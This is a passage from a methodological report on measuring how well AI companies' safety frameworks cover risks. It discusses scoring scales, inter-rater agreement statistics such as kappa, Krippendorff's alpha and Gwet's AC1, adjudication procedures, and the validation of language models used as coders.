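| C | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 4/18 = 22% |
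| D | 25% | 25% | 10% | 20% | 5/18 = 28% |

Framework C scores higher with SaferAI's spacing and Framework D scores higher with equal steps, even though the coders' judgments are the same. Equal steps are no more correct, because the gap between "partly" and "moderately" addressed has no natural size. Analysts can avoid the problem by counting how many risks reach a given level. Framework C has one risk at the 75% level and Framework D has none above the 25% level, and these counts stay the same whatever numbers analysts assign to the levels.

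Scales can also reward detail over soundness. SaferAI defines its levels largely by how much detail a framework gives, so a company can raise its score by writing more. But SaferAI scores evidence separately, which shows when a detailed description is poorly supported. G42 scored 90% for describing how secure its models should be at each capability level, but 10% for evidence that its security measures would achieve this. An analyst who scored only the description would have rated G42 among the best in the industry on security.

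The last problem is that a threshold can be set too high. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is among the most precise in any framework, which helps its score. But it requires the faster progress to last for several months, so AI would already have been speeding up AI research for that long before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been met. OpenAI's other thresholds may trigger sooner. One of Google DeepMind's levels has a similar weakness, since it applies once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up as a result. The company tries to compensate with alert thresholds, which should warn it before a model reaches a critical level, but the checklist gives a full mark with or without them.

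xAI's experience suggests that a low threshold may not last. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. A checklist would have given the draft a mark for a threshold without showing whether xAI would keep to it.

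### Presence and quality

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a heading that reads "We Assess Presence of Commitments, Not Quality". But their scale does involve some judgment of quality, since a score of 75% requires an approach that "demonstrates expertise and careful consideration". In practice, their scoring falls somewhere between recording presence, as METR does, and judging quality, as Alaga and colleagues want.

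Critics of the frameworks' substance think that even a perfect score would offer little reassurance. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from advanced AI, argued in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024) that evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't establish an upper limit on what it can do. If so, a company could earn all five marks for a risk, follow its framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model because its tests missed a dangerous ability.

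Google DeepMind's framework partly supports this by acknowledging that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing them, and it calls for conservative evaluations as a result. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework, which would earn a top grade for credibility, might be closer to a refusal to train any frontier model until someone can formally verify its safety than to a list of current best practices. A company could therefore have every feature on the checklist and still fall far short of that standard.

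Anyone can check a score for presence against the quoted sentence, whereas a grade for credibility depends heavily on who gives it. Two experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is might grade the same framework B and F, and neither could resolve the disagreement by pointing to the text.

This reply justifies coding for presence, but not ignoring quality altogether, because some weaknesses are visible in the text. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so Meta's model might not cross it if a rival's model was equally dangerous. Google DeepMind may likewise take into account whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards. Coders could add to the checklist whether the threshold depends on what other companies have released and whether it can trigger before the harm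 begins. Both questions are about quality, and a coder can answer them by quoting the framework.

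## Measuring agreement between human coders

Two people can apply the same codebook to the same sentence in a safety framework and give it different codes. Analysts therefore have at least two coders work separately on the same cells, then measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often the coders chose the same code. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) treat this agreement as a test of whether the codes reflect the documents or only the coders' quirks.

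### Raw agreement and chance

Suppose Coder A and Coder B compare one framework with a reference taxonomy of 24 categories and get these results:

| | B: covered | B: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: covered** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **A: not covered** | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| **Total** | 4 | 20 | 24 |

The two coders agree on 21 of the 24 categories, or 87.5%, but 18 of those 21 are categories that neither coder found in the document. Someone who marked all 24 categories as absent without reading the framework would agree with Coder A 79% of the time. Of the six categories that at least one coder marked as covered, the two agree on only three.

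Raw agreement has this problem whenever most cells are empty, as they usually are when an analyst compares a safety framework with a long list. The coders also reach different coverage figures, 5/24 (20.8%) for Coder A and 4/24 (16.7%) for Coder B.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by comparing the observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement that the coders would reach by luck, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

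To find $P_e$, the analyst keeps each coder's totals and calculates how often the two would match if their marks fell on categories at random. Both would mark a category as covered with probability 5/24 × 4/24, and both would mark it as uncovered with probability 19/24 × 20/24:

$$P_e = \frac{5 \times 4 + 19 \times 20}{24 \times 24} = \frac{400}{576} \approx 0.694 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.875 - 0.694}{1 - 0.694} \approx 0.59$$

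A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. These coders got about 59% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is much less reassuring than 87.5%.

### Graded scores, more coders and missing codes

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. That works for ones and zeros, but on a depth scale from 0 to 3, a dispute between 2 and 3 matters less than one between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

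$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the coders' scores}}{\text{average distance expected by chance}}$$

For example, two coders might score the same 20 cells, each using all four scores five times, and agree on 16 cells. Ordinary kappa is then 0.73, however far apart they are on the other four. Weighted kappa is 0.84 if they are one step apart on all four and 0.68 if they are two steps apart. Some analysts square the distances, which raises the 0.84 to 0.92 and leaves the 0.68 unchanged, so analysts need to report which weights they used. With unevenly spaced scores like SaferAI's, they also need to report whether they measured distance in percentage points or in steps.

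Both versions of kappa compare two coders who have scored everything. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of coders, works with labels, ranks or measurements, and tolerates gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha takes its estimate of chance from all the codes pooled together, instead of from each coder's own totals. Coders A and B produced 48 codes between them, 9 ones and 39 zeros, and disagreed three times. For two coders and two codes the formula becomes

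$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(48 - 1) \times 3}{39 \times 9} \approx 0.60$$

which is almost the same as their kappa.

In one of Krippendorff's own examples, four coders classify 12 items and leave 7 of the 48 codes blank. An item with only one code is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with, but all the other codes still count. Alpha is 0.74 if the codes are treated as plain labels and 0.82 if they are treated as ranks. Being able to calculate alpha despite gaps would help a coverage study in which one coder had to skip a company's framework because they had worked on it.

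Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha as the standard measure, partly because kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of marking categories. If one coder is consistently more generous than the other, kappa treats some of that difference as chance, and a systematic disagreement can even raise kappa. For example, if Coder A alone had marked all three disputed categories out of the 24, A would have six marks and B three. Kappa would rise slightly, from 0.59 to 0.60, and alpha would not change. But A's coverage figure would be 25%, twice B's 12.5%. For a coverage study, the failure of both statistics to reflect this difference seems a serious gap.

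### The prevalence effect

Now suppose the same two coders read a more thorough framework. They agree that it covers 11 categories and omits 10, and they again split two to one on the remaining three. Raw agreement is still 87.5%, but chance agreement falls to 50%:

$$P_e = \frac{13 \times 12 + 11 \times 12}{576} = 0.50 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.875 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.75$$

The coders disagree as often as before, but kappa has risen from 0.59 to 0.75. This is called the prevalence effect. For the same raw agreement, kappa tends to be lower when one code is much more common than the other. So a team that codes frameworks covering few risks tends to report a lower kappa than an equally careful team that codes frameworks covering more.

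When a category is rare, coders can agree on almost every case and still have a kappa near zero, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts on coding agents with human verdicts. For one rare kind of violation, agreement was 92.5% but kappa was −0.01.

Gwet's AC1 is the best-known attempt to fix this. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance differently. With two codes, and $\pi$ as the average share of cells that the coders mark as covered,

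$$P_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

AC1's estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1. According to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, the statistician Kilem Gwet considers chance agreement above 0.5 a sign that the method of calculating it is wrong. For the thin framework, $\pi$ is 9/48, chance agreement is 0.30 and AC1 is 0.82.

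The last row of this table adds a third case, in which the coders never agree that anything is covered.

| Both covered | Only A | Only B | Both uncovered | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 87.5% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 21 | 87.5% | −0.06 | 0.86 |

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) argue for AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, using three evaluators' ratings of 57 clinical trials. AC1 stays close to raw agreement when one code dominates, which seems fair to the coders in the first row. The third row is harder to defend, because AC1 is highest there even though the coders found none of the same categories in the framework. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* contains a similar case, with all the agreement on one code, a negative kappa and an AC1 very close to raw agreement.

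Which statistic is more suitable depends on how much credit coders deserve for agreeing on a zero. Two doctors who rule out a rare disease deserve credit because each has examined the patient, but two coders who agree that a safety framework doesn't discuss the welfare of AI systems have mostly noticed that the words aren't there. Coders need skill to judge borderline passages, which produce the ones and the disagreements. Kappa, the stricter statistic, therefore suits a coverage study better, although a low value may only mean that the framework gave the coders few chances to agree on a one. The simplest safeguard is to print the four counts so that readers can calculate either statistic.

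### How much agreement is enough

Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. Many researchers treat 0.667 as the pass mark. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, a chapter of an online textbook on text analysis, reports an alpha of 0.634 in a worked example and notes that it falls below the cut-off. By that standard, the coding of the thin framework falls short, while the coding of the thorough one supports tentative conclusions, even though the coders disagreed three times on each.

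Hayes and Krippendorff say the minimum acceptable alpha depends on the research problem. In their example, five observers read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how strong each article made the challenger look, on a scale from 0 to 3. Alpha was 0.76. By resampling the ratings 10,000 times, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The ratings are therefore safe to use if a study requires an alpha of at least 0.70, but a serious problem if it requires 0.80. Treating the four scores as unordered labels would have lowered alpha to 0.48, because most of the disagreements were only one point apart.

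Verbal labels are even less dependable than numerical cut-offs. A popular scheme by Landis and Koch has bands such as "moderate" and "substantial". In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, the same personality disorder diagnoses by one pair of clinicians gave a kappa of 0.565 (moderate) and an AC1 of 0.757 (substantial). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1 because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

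Cut-offs for kappa are unreliable when the sample is small. If Coders A and B had agreed on one of their three disputed categories, kappa for the thin framework would have been between 0.70 and 0.75 instead of 0.59. Analysts should therefore calculate agreement over the whole coverage matrix, which has 288 cells for twelve frameworks and 24 categories. Even then, the cells are not fully independent, because a coder who reads "may" generously in one framework will probably do so in the next.

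How much agreement is enough should also depend on how the coverage figure will be used. A finding that safety frameworks cover about a fifth of a list of risks would hold even if coders disagreed a good deal, but a ranking that puts one company two percentage points above another might not hold even with an alpha over 0.80.

### Who codes and who settles disputes

The procedure that takes the least work is for one person to code everything and publish a quotation and a reason for each cell. Readers can then check every 1 against the text. Zeros are harder to check, because readers would have to search the whole framework to confirm that a risk is missing. Having the same person code the documents again a few weeks later would show whether they are consistent, but not whether anyone else would assign the same codes.

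In SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, one researcher scored the criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored governance. Two other researchers then checked every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team repeated the process until few disagreements remained. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores.

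Having reviewers check a colleague's scores is a good way to catch oversights and to keep a 50% for one company comparable with a 50% for another. But people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, so the reviewers' approval is weaker evidence than a matching score from someone who had not seen the original. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage satisfies a criterion, and they offer their published reasons as the main safeguard. Without a second set of independent scores, nobody can calculate how often evaluators would disagree.

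The most demanding procedure is independent coding followed by adjudication, in which the coders settle the cells they disagree on. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, used it for a study of insurance whose design closely resembles a coverage matrix. Its rows are 55 threats from AI, such as deepfake fraud, and its columns are 26 insurance products and exclusions, making 1,430 cells. The documents were mostly insurers' product pages, press releases, regulatory filings and trade press reports. Each cell has one of four codes:

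- **Affirmative:** the public material says that the product covers losses from the threat.
- **Silent:** the product neither clearly covers the threat nor excludes it.
- **Excluded:** the product expressly rules the threat out.
- **No public position:** the product doesn't address the threat, or there is too little evidence to say.

Three people separately coded every cell, using the same evidence and decision rules. Language models helped them find sources and suggested how the rules might apply, but these suggestions never counted as votes. Coders had to finalise each cell before they saw a report comparing it with similar cells. The shared help from the models may still have made the coders slightly less independent, since a misleading suggestion could have nudged all three towards the same code.

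When the three coders disagreed, they discussed the evidence together. If they still disagreed, they chose the more conservative code, so a cell became "silent" if they were split between "affirmative" and "silent". Disputed exclusions became "silent" or "no public position", depending on the remaining evidence.

Leung and colleagues give no agreement figures in the paper itself and refer readers to supplementary material for the statistics and for each coder's votes. The published totals do show what such a figure would have to beat. In the final matrix, 17.0% of cells are affirmative, 8.9% silent, 6.4% excluded and 67.8% without a public position. Two coders who assigned codes at random in those proportions would agree on

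$$0.170^2 + 0.089^2 + 0.064^2 + 0.678^2 \approx 0.50$$

or half of all cells. Raw agreement of 75% would therefore be only halfway between chance and perfection.

A conservative tie-break is easy to apply and stops a study from overstating its main finding, but it biases the result in a known direction. If Coders A and B could not settle any of their three disputes and marked them all as uncovered, the framework's coverage would be 3/24, or 12.5%, which is lower than the figure either coder reached alone. Resolving every dispute the other way would give 6/24, or 25%. With a third coder, the team could instead take a majority vote, which does not consistently favor either result but can hide real ambiguity in the text behind a score of 1.

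### When coders agree on a mistake

High agreement shows that coders apply a rule in the same way, but the rule may still be wrong. The insurance study's codebook, for example, tells coders to mark a cell as affirmative if an insurer's product page names the threat, even though the contract might not pay for it. Three coders could agree on every cell and still be measuring only what insurers advertise. Leung and colleagues call their affirmative count an upper bound and expect that a rule requiring contract wording would produce substantially fewer affirmative cells.

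They also found an error of their own when they re-audited the matrix. They had credited one insurer with covering "AI-washing", in which a company misleads investors about its use of AI, but decided that this reading was too broad for their rules and removed it.

Coders of safety frameworks can agree because they make the same mistake. Two coders who both accept the acronym "CBRN" as enough for all four weapon types will agree perfectly on xAI's marks, but they would agree just as well if they both required a test for each type. Agreement statistics cannot show which rule better reflects what the company has promised.

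Training has a similar limitation, because coders who practise together and discuss hard cases develop shared habits that raise their agreement but are not written in the codebook. Hayes and Krippendorff require coders who are "common enough to be found elsewhere", so that another team could repeat the work. A coverage study can test whether others can repeat its coding by giving its codebook and a sample of cells to someone outside the team. This check would be especially useful for SaferAI's scores for G42, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and colleagues who review one another's work may share the same sympathies.

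### What a coverage study should publish

Analysts need to calculate agreement from the labels coders gave before adjudication, because once the coders have settled every dispute they agree on 100% of cells, however much they disagreed at first. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, is a good model. Two coders separately labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing any of them, and the study calculates Krippendorff's alpha from those original labels. A coverage matrix is usually small enough for two people to code in full, so analysts don't need to sample.

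The study should also report agreement for each category. In a matrix of 288 cells, 36 disagreements give 87.5% agreement overall, whether they are spread evenly or all fall in four categories, with the coders disagreeing on nine of the twelve frameworks in each. In the second case, the other 20 categories are sound and the definitions of those four need rewriting. The MIT repository's vague "governance failure" entry would probably be one of the four.

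*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends a version of kappa to cases where coders may put one item in several categories. It likewise recommends checking the value for each category. With only twelve frameworks, though, a plain count such as "agreed on 11 of 12" is more useful than a kappa for each category. If both coders marked all twelve as covering cyberattacks, chance agreement would be 100% and kappa couldn't be calculated, because the formula would divide by zero.

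Finally, readers need the headline figure for each coder as well as the adjudicated one, for example "12.5% after adjudication; 20.8% for Coder A and 16.7% for Coder B". These figures show whether one coder gives credit more readily than the other, which kappa and alpha can both miss. If the study ranks companies, it should also give each coder's ranking. If two companies swap places depending on the coder, the study should report them as tied.

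## Using language models as coders

Two people can code all 288 cells in a matrix of twelve safety frameworks and 24 risk categories, but a matrix of 1,000 laws and the same categories has 24,000 cells. Analysts have started using language models to code collections that large. A model that misreads a definition will usually apply the misreading to all 1,000 laws, whereas a person may notice after a few documents that the results look odd. Analysts therefore need to find the model's errors before they publish a coverage figure.

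### The steps of a model-based pipeline

An analyst can build a pipeline for coding risk coverage in six steps:

1. **Extract the text.** The analyst converts each document to plain text and checks that tables and footnotes have survived. If the conversion drops a table of thresholds, the model will report that the framework has none.
2. **Define the categories.** Each risk needs a written definition with examples of what to include and exclude, because a model given only a name has to guess its meaning.
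3. **Write the scoring prompt.** The prompt contains the definitions, the scale and the codebook's decision rules. It also restricts the model to the supplied text, since the model may have picked up other facts about the company in training.
4. **Require a quotation.** For every score above zero, the model must copy the passage that supports it. For a zero, it records that it found nothing.
5. **Record the score.** The analyst stores it with the model's reason, the exact version of the model and the prompt.
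6. **Check the results.** A program can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the document. A person then has to judge whether the quotation justifies the score.

A person needs to do the last step because a model can quote a framework accurately and still assign the wrong code. For example, a model asked whether G42's framework "addresses manipulation" could return a 1 and quote the company's statement that it may add thresholds for that risk. If the prompt included the rule that possible future thresholds don't count, the model should return a 0. The quotation would pass the automatic check in both cases.

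### The MIT and CSET governance map

The MIT AI Governance Map uses a pipeline of this kind to code laws and similar documents from AGORA, an archive run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In a pilot for *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify over 950 documents.

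CSET's summary of the pilot does not report how closely any of the models agreed with the reviewers. The pilot's six documents are also too few to measure accuracy for each category, because changing one code would move a category's agreement by 17 percentage points. A rare risk such as AI welfare may not have appeared in any of the six. In that case, the pilot could have shown whether a model finds coverage of AI welfare where there is none, but not whether it recognises actual coverage.

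CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April that extended the map to over 1,000 documents. Besides risks, the model now classifies each document's legislative status and the actors, industry sectors, AI lifecycle stages and kinds of AI system it covers.

According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of the April report, the team also replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident. MIT's interactive chart is consistent with this account, since its preset views of "good coverage" select documents that scored 3. A shorter scale gives coders fewer borderline cases to disagree about, but the change makes the new scores hard to compare with the pilot's.

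The two rounds produced similar results. AI system security, governance failure and lack of transparency were among the most covered risks in both, and AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort were among the least covered. Most of the documents counted come from the American government. According to the newsletter, most of the documents are binding laws or proposals for them, and 44% of those are in force, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. A high count for a risk therefore doesn't mean that many current laws address it.

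The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that it has evaluated the approach for reliability, but that a systematic validation study is still under way and it is using spot-checks to find misclassifications in the meantime. It has found that the model tends to score documents as covering a risk when they only contain governance-related language, and it advises readers to treat the map's scores as "indicative of broad patterns rather than precise measurements". The problem is worst in the "governance failure" category, whose high ranking MIT considers unusable. A likely reason, given in the newsletter, is that the model over-applies the category to broad terms like "risk management".

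### How over-attribution inflates a column

Errors of this kind do not raise every column of a coverage matrix equally. Suppose a model finds every document that covers a risk, but also wrongly credits a fraction $f$ of the documents that don't. Measured coverage is then

$$\text{measured} = \text{true} + f \times (1 - \text{true})$$

If $f$ is 20%, the model's coding will show 68% coverage for a risk that 60% of documents cover, which is a tolerable error. For a risk that only 5% of documents cover, it will show 24%, nearly five times the true figure. The error grows as risks get rarer because more documents omit them and can be miscoded as covering them.

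In MIT's map, the errors also cluster in categories that sound like governance, and nearly every document in AGORA is about governance. This makes the low rankings more believable than the high ones. If the model's main fault is that it overstates coverage, a category that still ranks near the bottom probably belongs there, though the model could also be missing unfamiliar descriptions of those risks.

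Safety frameworks would be an even harder test because they are risk management documents, and all twelve describe some form of internal accountability. A model with the same fault would probably mark all of them as covering governance failure, which would add 1/24, or about four percentage points, to each company's score. The ranking of companies would stay the same, so the analyst could not detect the error from it, but governance failure would appear to be the risk that the industry handles best.

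### Reliability checks in *Silent Revision*

Zhu's study of unannounced changes includes the most detailed reliability tests of model coding on safety frameworks. A Claude model assisted with the first pass over the 710 commitments, copying the relevant text from both versions and giving a reason and a confidence grade for each code. Zhu verified the quoted fields in 2,130 checks and notes that this shows only that the quotations are accurate. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the remaining 466, which led to one change.

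Three further checks used models as coders. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each.

| Check | Rows | Was the change material? | Was it announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three re-runs of the same model, compared with one another | 710 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Blind recoding of disputed rows, compared with Zhu's re-examined codes | 249 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with Zhu's codes | 50 | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

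In the first and last rows, the announcement figures include only changes for which coders had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent. (On all 710 rows, the re-runs agreed about announcements at 0.86, but many of those rows required no such choice.)

The 0.43 looks alarming but is mostly the prevalence effect. The recoding matched Zhu on 93% of the disputed rows. About 93% of those rows were material, so two coders who assigned codes at random in that proportion would already agree on

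$$0.93^2 + 0.07^2 \approx 0.87$$

of them, which leaves little room to do better than chance. These were also the hardest rows in the study, because Zhu selected every row on which at least one re-run had disagreed with the existing codes.

The results for announcements are a more serious problem, because their alpha of about 0.6 is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. The sample also has only 33 such changes, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. When Zhu asked the simpler question of whether the company's account pointed to the change at all, raw agreement rose from 76% to 94%.

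The re-runs had already differed from Zhu's coding at this boundary, using the "partially announced" code far more often. After rereading the disputed rows and settling the disagreements from the blind recoding, Zhu changed 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from silent to partially announced. The strict rate of 64% counts both, so those 84 recodings did not affect it. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118/392), but would have been 52% (202/392) if the 84 had stayed silent.

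Zhu's revisions probably improved the codes, because they followed a fresh reading of the texts. But they also moved the codes towards the re-runs, which partly explains why agreement between the re-runs and the final codes on announcements rose from about 0.70 to 0.85. This makes the later agreement figures less impressive. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the results and settled the disputes, and no one else independently coded any of the material. Zhu calls this the study's most consequential limitation and has released the coding package so that others can supply human codes.

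### The case for and against model coders

Language models can code many more documents than human teams can. Three people coded all 1,430 cells in the study of AI insurance, but coding 1,000 documents against 24 categories would take almost 17 times as much work. A model can also recode everything when a company revises its framework or the analyst corrects a definition. It can support every cell with a quotation and a reason, which SaferAI's researchers needed over 100,000 words to do for twelve companies.

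Model coding is also fairly repeatable, though this depends on the model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which eight models each classified the same AI incident reports three times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. An analyst using Haiku could therefore get a different coverage figure by running the same analysis again.

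However, a model that misinterprets "governance failure" will repeat the mistake, so its coding can be consistent and still wrong. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In Zhu's study, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with each other about announcements at 0.79, much better than either agreed with Zhu. The models may have applied the codebook more faithfully than Zhu, who wrote it, or they may have misread it in the same way. Because they belong to the same family, their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

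Small changes to a prompt can also change the codes. In the incident tracker test, two experts separately classified ten incidents and then agreed on a final label for each. One task was to assign a risk level under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. With the original prompt, four of the eight models did worse than chance on this task. The researchers then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications. Once the prompt contained all five, Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' final labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, both on this task and on the four others.

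This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the prompt may not work as well on new ones. MIT plans to set aside separate incidents to test this. Agreement between the two experts was also low for some tasks. Their weighted kappa for the severity of harm was only 0.31, so a model could match that level of agreement and still be unreliable.

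Another objection is that a language model may favour the company that made it. This applies especially to safety frameworks, since the companies that write them also make the models. Every model coder in Zhu's study was a Claude model, and Anthropic's own policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the headline rate, or 42%. By Zhu's final codes, 62% of Anthropic's changes were not fully announced, compared with 66% for the other companies. A gap that small is not evidence of favouritism, and Anthropic may have published fuller accounts of its changes. An analyst can still address the objection with little extra work by having a model from another developer code the same documents and reporting any company whose score differs.

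### Where models fail at qualitative coding

Models can look accurate on a coding task mainly because the right answer is usually that a code does not apply. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, tested four leading models on 263 comments explaining whether a piece of software was vulnerable. Four human annotators had already coded the comments, and the study tested whether each model could replace one of them. The nine codes included whether a comment mentioned a line of the program, a possible exploit or uncertainty.

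The models' accuracy was over 75%, but it fell to about half that after correction for chance. Camporese and colleagues had given the models an advantage by letting them see the other annotators' codes. They tried prompts with only the names of the codes, with full definitions and examples, and with cases that had divided the annotators. Only the definitions improved the results markedly, and they helped with some codes much more than others. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably replace a human annotator.

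Short, informal comments are harder to interpret than a company's edited policy, and newer models may do better. But a coverage matrix has a similarly high share of zeros, so raw accuracy would also overstate how well a model codes it.

Research on company documents suggests that models are better at finding passages than at classifying them. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski (2026) ran a two-stage pipeline on 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies and compared its output with 474 passages that people had annotated. The pipeline found most of the relevant passages but agreed only moderately with the annotators about how to label them. It classified 41.2% of the 2025 reports as mentioning AI as a risk and only 4.3% as saying anything substantive about it. The first figure is probably more reliable, because deciding what counts as "substantive" requires finer judgement. For the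 same reason, analysts of safety frameworks should trust a model's breadth scores more than its depth scores.

With only twelve frameworks to code, a model may be most useful for checking human coders' work. For the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents, people filled in 1,350 fields from public documents, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. GPT-5.2 then searched for inaccuracies, and people checked every correction it suggested. In a coverage study, a model could search for passages that contradict each zero. The human coders would need to read only one passage to rule out a false alarm.

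### Validating and correcting a model's codes

Zhu cites research by Pangakis and colleagues showing that a language model's accuracy varies by task and needs checking against human labels for each concept. Analysts who use a model to fill in a coverage matrix therefore need to check its labels against human ones in each category.

To check a model's coding, the analyst should take two samples for each category, one from the documents that the model marked as covering the risk and another from those it marked as not covering it. A simple random sample of all the documents may miss rare categories. For example, one of the risks in the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues analysed appeared in only 16 of them, so a random sample of 50 would have about a 29% chance of including none of the 16. If the model marked only 16 documents as covering a risk, people can check them all.

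At least two people should code the sample independently, without seeing the model's answers. The sample must not include any documents the analyst used to improve the prompt.

The analyst can then calculate two rates for each category. The confirmation rate, $c$, is the share of the model's ones that people accept. The miss rate, $m$, is the share of its zeros that people change to ones. If the model gave $N_1$ ones and $N_0$ zeros, the corrected estimate is

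$$\text{corrected coverage} = \frac{c N_1 + m N_0}{N_1 + N_0}$$

Suppose a model codes 1,000 documents for governance failure and marks 400 of them as covering it, so that measured coverage is 40%. People code 100 of the 400 and confirm 50. They also code 100 of the other 600 and find two that the model missed:

$$\frac{0.50 \times 400 + 0.02 \times 600}{1{,}000} = \frac{200 + 12}{1{,}000} = 21.2\%$$

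The true figure is probably between about 17% and 25%, given the size of the samples. Almost half of the measured coverage was therefore due to error. The analyst discovered this by having people code 200 documents instead of 1,000.

Each category needs its own rates. Applying the average confirmation rate for the whole matrix would leave the estimate for governance failure too high and push estimates for sounder categories, such as privacy, too low. Analysts also can't apply rates from one kind of document to another. The model in the earlier example wrongly credits 20% of the documents that don't cover a risk. When 60% of documents cover the risk, 12% of the model's ones are false, but when 5% do, 79% are false. An analyst who measured the confirmation rate on laws and then applied it to safety frameworks could therefore be badly wrong, even if the model read both equally well.

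The formula corrects a total but doesn't show which of the unchecked documents the model got wrong. A corrected total is enough for a claim about 1,000 laws, but a table that gives Meta a 1 and Cohere a 0 needs each score to be right, because the companies and anyone comparing them will care about individual scores. For safety frameworks, people should therefore check every 1 and any 0 that a second model disputes.

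## How coding choices change the headline figure

Once the coders finish, the analyst reduces their matrix of scores to a headline figure. The same matrix can produce figures as far apart as 17% and 100%, because the analyst decides how high a score must be to count as coverage, which risks to include and how much weight to give each one.

### Six figures from one set of scores

Framework E is an invented framework that coders have scored on 12 risk categories, using the earlier depth scale from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a threshold with a response tied to it).

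| Domain | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber misuse | 3, 3, 2 | 8 of 9 |
| Loss of control | 2, 1 | 3 of 6 |
| Societal risks | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 15 |
| Present harms | 0, 0 | 0 of 6 |

The analyst could publish any of these figures:

| Headline figure | Calculation | Result | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories mentioned | 6/12 | 50% | None |
| Categories scoring at least 2 | 4/12 | 33% | Higher bar |
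| Categories scoring 3 | 2/12 | 17% | Highest bar |
| Average score | 12/36 | 33% | Partial credit instead of a bar |
| Domains touched | 3/4 | 75% | Domains counted instead of categories |
| Categories mentioned, first two domains only | 5/5 | 100% | Narrower scope |

Raising the minimum score for coverage from 1 to 2 excludes the two categories that the framework only mentions. Raising it to 3 excludes two more, for which the company has promised to act but has not set a threshold.

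The average score matches the second row only by coincidence. If the company added thresholds for the two categories that score 2, the average would rise to 14/36, or 39%, while the share of categories scoring at least 2 would stay at 33%.

The 75% figure for domains touched depends on a single cell. If another coder judged the one mention of a societal risk too vague to count, that figure would fall to 50%. The share of categories mentioned would fall from 50% to 42%, and the average score from 33% to 31%.

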